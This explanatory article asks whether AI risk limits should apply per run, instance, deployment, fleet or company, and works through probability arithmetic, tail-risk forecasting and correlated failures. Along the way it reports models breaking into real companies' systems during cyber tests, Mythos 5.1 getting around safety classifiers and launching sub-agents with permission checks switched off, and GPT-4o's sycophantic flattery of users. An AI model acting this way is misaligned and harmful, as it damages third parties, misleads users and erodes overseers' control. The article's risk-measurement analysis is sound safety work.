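# Counting AI Risk: Should Limits Apply to Each Instance, Each Deployment or the Whole Fleet?

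## What an AI risk threshold limits, and the units it can be counted in

An AI risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm from an artificial intelligence system. If the risk is above the limit, an activity such as releasing the system to the public may not go ahead without further measures. Older industries have used such limits for decades. Aviation regulators state theirs per flight hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. AI has no agreed unit of this kind. If a government decided to accept at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, it would still have to specify whether the 1% applies to one running copy of a model, one product, or everything a developer operates.

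Choosing what a risk threshold should count is hard because AI models can be copied. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. A hypothetical developer serves one set of weights in three ways. The public uses its chat product for a million tasks a day. Other companies' software sends another 500,000 through a programming interface (API). Inside the company, 3,000 agents, which are copies of the model that use tools such as a code editor to work through multi-step jobs, each finish 20 tasks a day. The same file therefore handles 1,560,000 tasks a day across three settings with different users and safeguards, with perhaps 12,000 copies running at the busiest moment.

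A risk limit can reasonably be applied to each instance, each deployment or the whole fleet, but the choice greatly changes how much total risk it allows. A limit of 1% per year on all copies of a model combined allows an average of one catastrophe per century. The same limit applied separately to each of 12,000 copies running all year allows an average of 120 catastrophes per year.

### Limits on risk, on ability and on computing power

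Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models by what they measure. A compute threshold measures the computation used in training. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on its provider. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a pause. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold measures harm directly, as a likelihood paired with a severity.

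Koessler and her co-authors give each of these a different role. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is only loosely related to danger, so they would use it as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Ability is more closely related to harm, but it is still a proxy, because the damage also depends on how many malicious people have access, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Risk is the quantity people care about, and in theory a risk threshold would settle the decision. In practice the estimates are too poor, because there are few past incidents to learn from, engineers understand little about why these systems fail, and companies hold the facts about abilities and usage while governments hold the intelligence about attackers.

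Because of that weakness, they recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model that maps the steps from an ability to a harm. The company uses this model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which has safeguards attached and is what the company mainly relies on from day to day. The risk threshold can also inform release decisions directly, as one consideration among several. Company practice also leans toward capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum found to be the most common kind in its field's safety frameworks.

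Training compute stays the same however widely people use the finished model. Capability also stays the same if testers measure it on a single copy, since the thousandth copy can do what the first can. Risk grows with use, so the choice of unit matters most for risk thresholds. It also matters to a company that relies on capability thresholds, because deciding what level of biological skill makes the risk unacceptable requires assuming some number of users. The answer for a hundred vetted scientists will differ from the answer for ten million members of the public.

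### What a risk threshold must specify

Koessler and colleagues argue that people have to specify which risk they mean before they can say how much of it is acceptable. This includes specifying the type of harm (deaths, injuries or economic damage), perhaps divided further by how the harm comes about, so that deaths from a biological attack and deaths from a cyberattack on a power grid fall under separate limits. A narrower category covers a smaller share of the total risk, so its limit should be stricter. For example, US rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later had a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is roughly the same total.

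The period works in the same way, since a shorter period holds less of the total risk and needs a lower number. The paper suggests that 12 months may suit AI because it matches the yearly business cycle, but notes that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month count would miss a weapon finished in the third year. For territory, nuclear rules can concentrate on people who live near the plant. AI companies sell their services worldwide, and a cyberattack can reach any connected computer, so the paper suggests that the territory may have to be unrestricted.

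A threshold also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by the model. The minimum is the "but-for" test from law, under which a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. On its own, this test would include a huge number of cases in which the model contributed only slightly. A threshold might therefore cover only first-order effects. Harm to a user would count, and so would harm that a criminal causes with the model's help, but the lost income of a worker whom AI displaces would not. Where AI worsens an existing danger, the threshold also needs a baseline from which to measure the increase.

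Nothing on this list concerns the number of copies, but the same reasoning about scope applies. If a limit on one hazard must be stricter than a limit on three, a limit on one running copy must be stricter than a limit on 12,000, assuming both should permit the same total harm. Koessler and her co-authors do not extend the reasoning this way. They attach the threshold to the decision whether to start a large training run or release a model. In one of their examples, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum likewise attaches risk limits to "the deployment of a frontier AI model or system".

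If the limit is tied to a decision, the most natural reading is that the estimate should cover everything that follows from that decision within the chosen period, however many copies that involves. This works if a company makes one large decision and forecasts usage well. But the invented developer probably made many small ones. It opened the chat product in March, added the API in June, doubled its customers' usage limits in September and let the number of internal agents climb from 300 to 3,000 without any meeting. Each step may pass if it is assessed separately, even if together they exceed the limit. If the developer assesses only the first step, the estimate describes a product far smaller than the one now running.

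### Risk per unit of time

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a later proposal by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. (Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.) They want developers to express this limit as probability times severity per unit of time. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, for instance, comes to an expected loss of $5 million a year. Where nobody can put a figure on severity, they would accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as a ceiling of 10% a year on the chance "that an LLM [large language model] enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure".

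The example specifies a period, a kind of harm and a form of causation. Its unit is less clear, because "an LLM" can mean any LLM or each LLM separately. Suppose ten models are each exactly at the limit and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them enables such an attack within the year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. All ten comply if the limit applies to each model separately, but their combined risk is more than six times the limit if it applies to all of them together. The word "aggregate" in the definition favours applying it to all of them together.

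Other parts of the framework suggest different ways of counting. The authors compare the tolerance to a budget, which they divide among capabilities, not among products or copies. A developer that concentrates on coding, for example, might allocate more of it to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. They also suggest that a company keep a risk register, a running list of its risks, which could show the level of the riskiest model for each risk. That figure can be well below the company's total risk. A company with five models, each with an independent 0.4% yearly chance of causing some disaster, would enter 0.4%, although the models' combined chance would be about 2%.

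The same mixture appears in the measurements Campos and colleagues propose for checking safeguards. To measure how easily users can "jailbreak" a model (talk it past its restrictions), they suggest either a test score or the number of jailbroken API interactions per month. If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, the test score stays the same but the monthly number doubles. A developer could therefore meet a target for the test score and miss one for the monthly number with the same safeguard in place.

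### The units

The possible units range from a single task to a whole company. The counts in the table are for the invented developer, which for simplicity has only one model.

| Unit | Definition | Count in the invented case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One execution of a model on one task, from first input to final output | 1,560,000 a day | The number of runs; harm that builds up over several of them |
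| Instance | One running copy of a model with its own context, memory and tools; it may carry out one run or many | 12,000 at the busiest moment | Other instances, and what passes between them |
| Model | A trained set of weights, which any number of instances can share | 1 | Users, tools, safeguards and amount of use |
| Deployment | One setting in which a developer makes a model available, with its own users, tools and safeguards | 3 | The same weights in other settings |
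| Fleet | All running instances of one model, across all its deployments | 1 | The developer's other models; models still in training |
| Company total | The risk from all models and deployments of one developer taken together | 1 | Every other developer |

A run is the easiest of these units to test, since an evaluator can set the same task a thousand times and count the failures. A per-run limit is also the easiest to satisfy without preventing the harm, because a person who wants help with an attack can split the request into twenty harmless-looking pieces so that no single run looks like a violation.

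The boundaries of an instance are less obvious. The context is the text the model is working from at a given moment, and one machine in a data centre commonly works on many contexts at once, so a single computer can run many instances. Instances also vary in how long they last. A chat instance may last four minutes, while an internal agent may run for weeks and keep notes from one task to the next, which lets an early mistake or a planted instruction affect its later runs. Duration matters when choosing the exposure, which is the quantity a risk is divided by to get a rate, such as runs, flight hours or reactor-years. If each of the million daily chat tasks opens a new instance for four minutes, the chat product accounts for about 67,000 instance-hours a day. The 3,000 agents, running around the clock, account for 72,000. The chat product starts more than 300 times as many instances as the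 agents but has slightly less total running time.

Developers and lawmakers use "model" more often than any other unit on the list, but it fits a risk limit badly in one respect, because a set of weights harms nobody until someone runs it, and the amount of harm then depends on who runs it and what tools they connect. The unit does suit questions about ability. It also suits questions about theft, because a thief who takes the weights gets all of the model's abilities without the safeguards.

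Most safeguards are specific to a deployment, and so are the facts needed to estimate risk, such as who the users are and whether the system can run code or send email. But developers largely decide where one deployment ends and another begins, so a company that finds one large deployment over its limit can describe it as two smaller ones. A limit on each deployment also doesn't account for a person who fails to get help through the chat product and then succeeds through the API.

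Counting risk across the fleet closes both of those gaps for a single model. It leaves out the developer's other models and any model still in training, and Campos and colleagues warn that a loss of control could happen during training, before deployment. It also misses copies that run outside the developer's deployments, such as stolen ones. The company total covers all the developer's models, including those in training, but not other companies' models. If three developers each stay at a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined chance is just under 3%, assuming their risks are independent. A tolerance for AI systems as a whole, which Campos and colleagues define, would therefore have to be divided among companies before any of them could know its share.

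### One model with two names

Real products do not always fit these definitions neatly. On September 1, 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The launch page, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, confirms that the weights are identical. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model.

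Under the definitions above, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model despite their names, and that model has more than two deployments. The public can use Fable 5.1 in a chat product, in the programming tool Claude Code, through an API and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, and Anthropic plans to give vetted security workers access with relaxed cyber safeguards. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

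A capability threshold applies to the shared weights. Anthropic ran its threshold assessments on Mythos 5.1 because, in its view, this version reflects the model's underlying abilities. It treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the scarce experts a team would need to make a novel one. Both findings also apply to Fable 5.1, because the two versions have the same weights.

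A risk estimate cannot carry over so simply from one version to the other, because their safeguards differ. Anthropic put both through an automated audit of about 720 test investigations each. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests, while Mythos 5.1 had all but the cyber ones. Mythos 5.1 cooperated slightly more often with forbidden hacking requests, which Anthropic attributes to the missing filters. A single risk figure for "the model" would combine a service that anyone can buy with one that only vetted users can reach. The name Mythos 5.1 also refers to more than one configuration. The system card describes it as having no safeguards in the explanation of the capability tests, but Anthropic ran it with most of them in this audit.

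### Runs that change model, and agents that start agents

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 also make it harder to count risk by model. When a classifier detects a risky request, it can end the conversation or hand the work to a less capable model. In its tests, Anthropic sent blocked cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and blocked requests about biology or AI research to Claude Opus 5. A long task can therefore start on one model and finish on another, within what the user sees as one conversation. Anyone counting by model has to assign any resulting harm to one model's fleet or the other's, even though the first model may have done the preparation and the second the damaging step.

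Counting by deployment handles this case best, since the run starts and ends in the same product with the same user. Anthropic took a similar view when it audited "the full system". It found that the handover made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the substitute model was less well aligned (less inclined to act as its developer intends), but also less able to give serious help to an attacker. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have shown neither effect. Someone who needs figures for each model could count such a run under both, as long as nobody later adds the two figures together, which would count the run twice.

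Agents that start other agents raise the opposite problem, because one job then involves many instances. Given a large job, an agent may launch several sub-agents, hand each a piece and assemble the results. Each sub-agent is an instance because it has its own context. It also receives an input and returns an output, so on a literal reading it completes a separate run. Suppose a lead agent and nine sub-agents do each job together, and one job in 10,000 ends in harm. The rate is 1 in 10,000 per job but 1 in 100,000 per run. A developer that switched from single agents to teams of ten could report a tenfold improvement while causing as much harm as before. A per-run limit therefore needs either a figure for runs per job or a rule that counts the whole job as one run.

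Anthropic's monitoring of its internal users shows how much such details matter. It found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare ones in which it launched sub-agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic gives the frequency as fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion ordinarily means one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single run. If a run had 200 completions and each case fell in a different run, a rate just under 0.01% could affect nearly 2% of runs. The true figure may be far lower, but readers can't work it out from the published rate without the number of completions per run, which isn't given with it.

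These cases are also a problem for the definition of a deployment, which assumes that the safeguards in a setting are the ones the developer put there. A sub-agent that runs without permission checks works for the same user in the same product as its parent, but under weaker restrictions than the ones anyone assessed.

### Fine-tuned and distilled versions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually to suit it to one purpose. This changes the weights, so by the definition it produces a new model. (Some methods leave the original weights alone and add a small extra set, and the definition doesn't settle whether the result is a new model.) Evaluators do not apply the definition strictly when they measure ability. Anthropic had its biology and chemistry experts test an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, whose weights differ from the released model's. That version lacked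 the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, since refusals would have hidden its abilities. Anthropic describes the earlier version as representative, which is reasonable for measuring ability but would not be for measuring risk, because a version that refuses nothing is more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that often refuses.

A strict reading also opens a way around any limit on fleets. If 200 business customers each fine-tune the same model, the result is 200 models with 200 small fleets. Suppose each fleet has an independent 0.01% chance per year of causing some serious harm. Each is well under a yearly limit of 0.1% per fleet, but the chance that at least one causes such harm in a year is about 2%. A limit on fleets would need to treat versions with a common ancestor as one model for this purpose, or rely on the company total to catch them.

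In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one and so acquires much of its ability without access to its weights. Anthropic describes distillers using thousands of fake accounts on an industrial scale, and it calls the practice a safety risk because the copied abilities can then reach the public without adequate safeguards. The copy has different weights and usually a different owner, so it falls outside all of the original developer's units, including the company total, although harm from it might well pass the but-for test. Whether the original developer must count that harm depends on the rule about causation, and a rule limited to first-order effects would probably exclude it.

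## How a small risk per run adds up across many runs

Every unit larger than a run, from one deployment to a whole company, contains many runs, so its risk depends on the risk of each run and the number of runs. Suppose each run has the same probability p of ending in a harmful event and the runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the odds for any other. Two quantities then describe the risk from N runs.

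The expected number of events is Np, because each run contributes p events on average and averages add. A single run passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all N runs pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one run causes harm is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

While Np is well below 1, the expected number of harmful events and the chance of at least one are almost equal. As N grows further, the expected number keeps rising in proportion, but the chance cannot exceed 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and treat the chance of at least one as roughly Np, which is 1. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, so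 more than a third of days would pass without any. Np also remains the correct expected number if the runs are not independent. The formula for the chance of at least one does not hold in that case, because copies that fail together produce fewer bad days with more events on each.

### Three break-ins and 141,006 runs

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs, each a single attempt by a model at one evaluation, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The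 runs that went wrong took between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and one involved more than 2,000 separate actions.

The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but the connection was not necessarily open in all of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the figure as the number of runs with an open connection. If only a tenth of the runs had one, the rate among those would be ten times the rate for the whole set.

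The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company, whose web domain shared a name with the fictional target. Counting runs gives 6 in 141,006, or about 4.3 in 100,000. Counting incidents gives 3 in 141,006, or about 2.1 in 100,000, which is 1 in 47,000. The lower figure is better suited to a formula that assumes runs are independent, because the four attacks resulted from the same coincidence of names and so are not four separate pieces of evidence. Using the higher figure would double every expected number calculated from it.

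In September Anthropic revised the count. Its first search had missed the transcripts, or written records, of some runs that also turned out to have internet access. One of them recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The missed transcripts also belong in the denominator, so the new rate is not 4 in 141,006. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the earlier 1 in 47,000. The rate fell because the larger total included many runs that gave a model little reason to attack anyone, while the number of incidents barely changed.

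A count also includes only the events that somebody finds. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the January case went undiscovered until August. So 3 in 141,006 is the result of one search, and the true rate could be higher.

### Why a limit on p does not limit the total

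The invented developer from earlier has 3,000 internal agents that each finish 20 tasks a day. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that every task carries the same risk as one of Anthropic's test runs. The agents complete 60,000 tasks a day, so the expected number of break-ins is 60,000 × 0.0000213, or about 1.3 a day. The chance of at least one break-in on any day is 72%.

| Runs | Equivalent to | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
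|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A pre-release test | 0.02 | 2% |
| 6,000 | One day of 300 agents | 0.13 | 12% |
| 60,000 | One day of 3,000 agents | 1.3 | 72% |
| 141,006 | Anthropic's July review | 3 | 95% |
| 21,900,000 | One year of 3,000 agents | 466 | Almost 100% |

When this developer went from 300 agents to 3,000, p did not change, but the expected number of break-ins rose from about one every eight days to more than one a day. A rule limiting each run to a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a break-in would have allowed both fleets, and it would allow 30,000 agents as well. No per-run limit above zero caps the expected total, because the total keeps growing with the number of runs.

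A limit on the risk per run, p, controls the total risk only if the number of runs, N, is also capped. If at most T expected events are acceptable in a period, p must be no higher than T/N. To keep the chance of any break-in below 1% a year across 21.9 million runs, the developer would need to keep p below about 1 in 2.2 billion, and would have to halve p every time usage doubled.

The length of a run also matters. These agents spend a little over an hour on each task, far less than the 10 to 34 hours of the runs that went wrong at Anthropic. If they worked on 20-hour jobs instead, they would finish 3,600 a day, and at the same p the expected rate would fall to one break-in every 13 days. But p probably would not stay the same, since a longer run gives a model more opportunities to do something harmful. That is a reason to consider measuring exposure in hours of work, at least for agents.

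### What a test of 1,000 runs can show

Before release, a developer has far fewer runs to go on. If the chance of a break-in on each run, p, is 2.1 in 100,000, a developer who tests 1,000 runs has a (1 − p)^1,000, or about 98%, chance of seeing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in requires about 141,000 runs, which is the solution to (1 − p)^N = 0.05. This matches the size of Anthropic's review because the review found three break-ins, and when the expected number is three, the chance of seeing none is e^−3, or about 5%.

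By the same arithmetic, if N runs pass without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". For 1,000 clean runs that ceiling is 0.3%, about 140 times the rate in the example. At 60,000 runs a day, that would mean 180 break-ins daily. Testing helps even less with the annual limit of 1%. Confirming that p is no higher than 1 in 2.2 billion would take about 6.5 billion clean runs, which the 3,000 agents would need roughly 300 years to complete.

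Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95% interval for a count of three rare, independent events is 0.62 to 8.77 expected events. Dividing by 141,006 gives a rate between 0.4 and 6.2 in 100,000. For the 3,000 agents, that means between one break-in every four days and nearly four a day. The interval accounts only for chance, not for undetected events or the uncertain denominator, and applying it to the agents assumes that their daily work resembles Anthropic's tests.

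### Why the test runs are not a sample of ordinary use

That assumption is a poor one. Anthropic told the models to attack a computer system, said they had no internet access, and did not specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its released products. One outside company had built all the evaluations, and a misconfiguration left the internet connection open each time. In several incidents, the model could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere.

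Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. When it ran its current cyber classifiers on the transcripts of the three July incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each, and a single flag is enough to end a session. This suggests that the rate for everyday work is much lower than 2 in 100,000. But everyday work also includes people who want to cause harm and agents that have internet access by design, so the test figure is not an upper limit on the risk of other kinds of incident.

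Later tests showed that the risk depends strongly on the situation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets, and counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, a single value of p is unlikely to describe both this exercise and the 141,006 runs.

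The formulas still work if each run has its own probability. The expected number of events is then the sum of all the probabilities, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). But a test can easily miss risk that is concentrated in a few runs. Suppose that 6 of the developer's 60,000 daily runs fall into a situation where the model does harm 30% of the time, and the rest are practically safe. The expected number is 1.8 events a day, all from those six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including none of them. More tests of the same size would mostly miss them too, so it would be more useful to learn how dangerous the worst runs can get.

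### Forecasting from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a way to do this for single queries. Testers usually send each query to the model once and record whether the response was harmful. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on another. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each query, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. Two queries that both produced harmless responses on the first attempt may have elicitation probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

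Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. A test of 1,000 queries can be expected to include about one from the top 0.1%, but a deployment of 100,000 will probably include one from the top 0.001%, which the test is too small to contain. To estimate that query's elicitation probability, they convert each probability p from the test into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and other maxima, gives some reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the resulting score back into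 a probability.

Suppose, in a made-up case, that the top 1% of queries each have at least a 10^−6 chance of producing harmful output, and the top 0.1% at least a 10^−4 chance. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4 when the number of queries rises tenfold, so extending the straight line multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase. At 10,000 queries it is 2.67, and the worst query produces harmful output about 0.2% of the time. At 100,000 it is 1.78, and the rate is about 1.7%. The original test of 1,000 queries would very probably have produced no harmful output.

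Jones and colleagues use the method to forecast three things: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful. They call the last one aggregate risk and calculate it with the product formula above. It can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

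To check the forecasts, the researchers used requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents or techniques. A version of Claude without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers treated between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and up to 90,000 others as the deployment, then compared each forecast with what happened. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of responses.

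The forecasts for the worst query missed by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the original forecasts came within a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 test queries missed by a factor of about 20 on average.

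The forecasts were more accurate in two other experiments. In a smaller one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated actual responses and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecast for the worst query was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as avoiding a shutdown, under thousands of different standing instructions. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average.

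These results are accurate enough to use for warning a developer that a behaviour will probably appear, but hardly enough to show compliance with a numerical limit. If the limit is a 1% chance, a forecast of 0.2% appears to meet it, but the true chance would be 4% if the forecast were too low by a factor of 20.

The researchers tested the method only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but a year of the 3,000 agents' work is almost 22,000 times larger than a 1,000-run test. The researchers also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Finally, they studied short responses, which are quick to repeat. Running each of 1,000 ten-hour agent tasks 100 times would take a million agent-hours, or about two weeks of nonstop work by all 3,000 agents.

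The break-ins at Anthropic point to a more basic difficulty with extrapolating from tests. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution within bounds. Extrapolating from its earlier tests could not have been expected to cover that situation.

### Cheaper estimates of rare behaviour

Researchers have since found ways to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activations to make a deliberately unsafe version, which produces harmful responses often enough to study. They then weight each response by how much less likely the original model would be to produce it. This lets them estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. They also tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful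 requests. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, and at least once to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Innocent rewording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses. Its method breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. If 10% of prompts produce a mildly bad response, 10% of those produce a worse one, and the pattern holds for two more steps, the worst outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but researchers never have to estimate a probability smaller than 10%.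 The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive text.

However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A risk limit for a deployment or a fleet would need that estimate. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic conversations, but according to Eshra and colleagues it loses resolution when events are sufficiently rare.

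## Why copies of one model can fail together

The formula for the chance of at least one harmful event assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. They have the same weights and often use the same servers and tools, and their developer trained them with methods that its competitors also use. A fault in any of these can make many copies fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

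Suppose a developer runs 10,000 instances, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is one a day whether or not the instances fail independently. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails on a given day, usually only one or two, and ten or more fail on only about one day in 9 million. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them fail or none does, the daily chance of any failure falls to 0.01%, or about one day in 27 years, but all 10,000 fail on that day.

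The wording of a limit therefore decides which of these fleets complies. A limit of 1% on the daily chance of any failure would forbid the independent fleet and allow the correlated one. A limit of one in a million on the daily chance of 1,000 simultaneous failures would do the opposite. A limit on the expected number of failures would allow both fleets or forbid both, although most people would not treat them the same. If one of a hospital's record-keeping agents fails, the staff can do its work by hand for a day. They could not do that if every agent in every hospital failed on the same morning, so 10,000 failures at once may do far more harm than 10,000 spread over 27 years.

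### The beta-factor model

Real fleets fall between these extremes. The simplest way to describe such fleets is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It splits each unit's failure probability p into a share β from common causes, which disable every similar unit together, and a share 1 − β from causes that affect only that unit.

The model was designed for backup equipment. If a plant has two pumps and each fails to start one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent. If β is 0.1, a common cause disables both pumps one time in 10,000, which makes a double failure about a hundred times more likely. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too.

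For the 10,000 instances, the expected number of failures stays at one a day for every value of β, but the other figures change:

| β | Chance of any failure in a day | Chance that a common cause disables all 10,000 in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | None |
| 0.01 | 62.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 59.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

A small β is very hard to detect in ordinary operation. The fleets with β at 0 and at 0.01 have nearly the same number of bad days, so a developer could not tell them apart from a year of daily failure counts. But the fleet with β at 0.01 has a one-in-a-million chance each day of losing every instance. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and AI developers have few such records.

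The model also assumes that a common cause disables every unit. That assumption is often too strong for AI, where a shared fault may only make each copy more likely to fail.

### Shared weights: the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts the number of active users worldwide at 500 million. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after the release got the updated model, though not all users received bad advice.

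The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This kind of failure requires a different calculation from the all-or-nothing one. Suppose a faulty update is running on 1% of days and gives each of the 10,000 instances a 1 in 100 chance of failing that day, and no instance fails on other days. Each instance still has an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a day, and the expected number of failures is still one a day. But 99% of days pass without any failure, and the other 1% have about 100 failures each. Once one instance has failed, the chance that any other instance fails that day is 1 in 100, which is 100 times the average.

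These faults should be easier to find in testing than rare independent failures, because every copy under test has the fault. In the example, 1,000 test runs of the faulty update would almost certainly include at least one failure. But the testers have to be looking for it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. Trying it on more users would probably not have changed the decision, because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

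### Shared infrastructure: one tester, several developers

Models with different weights can still fail together if they share infrastructure, such as servers, networks and test environments. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its July review all involved environments built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. In August 2026, Meta said one of its models had also hacked a company during an Irregular test, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey report for Reuters that Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

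A similar case at Google became public in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests also run by Irregular. The exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the model was not supposed to have internet access. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues caused the cases at other developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names OpenAI as another developer whose models compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

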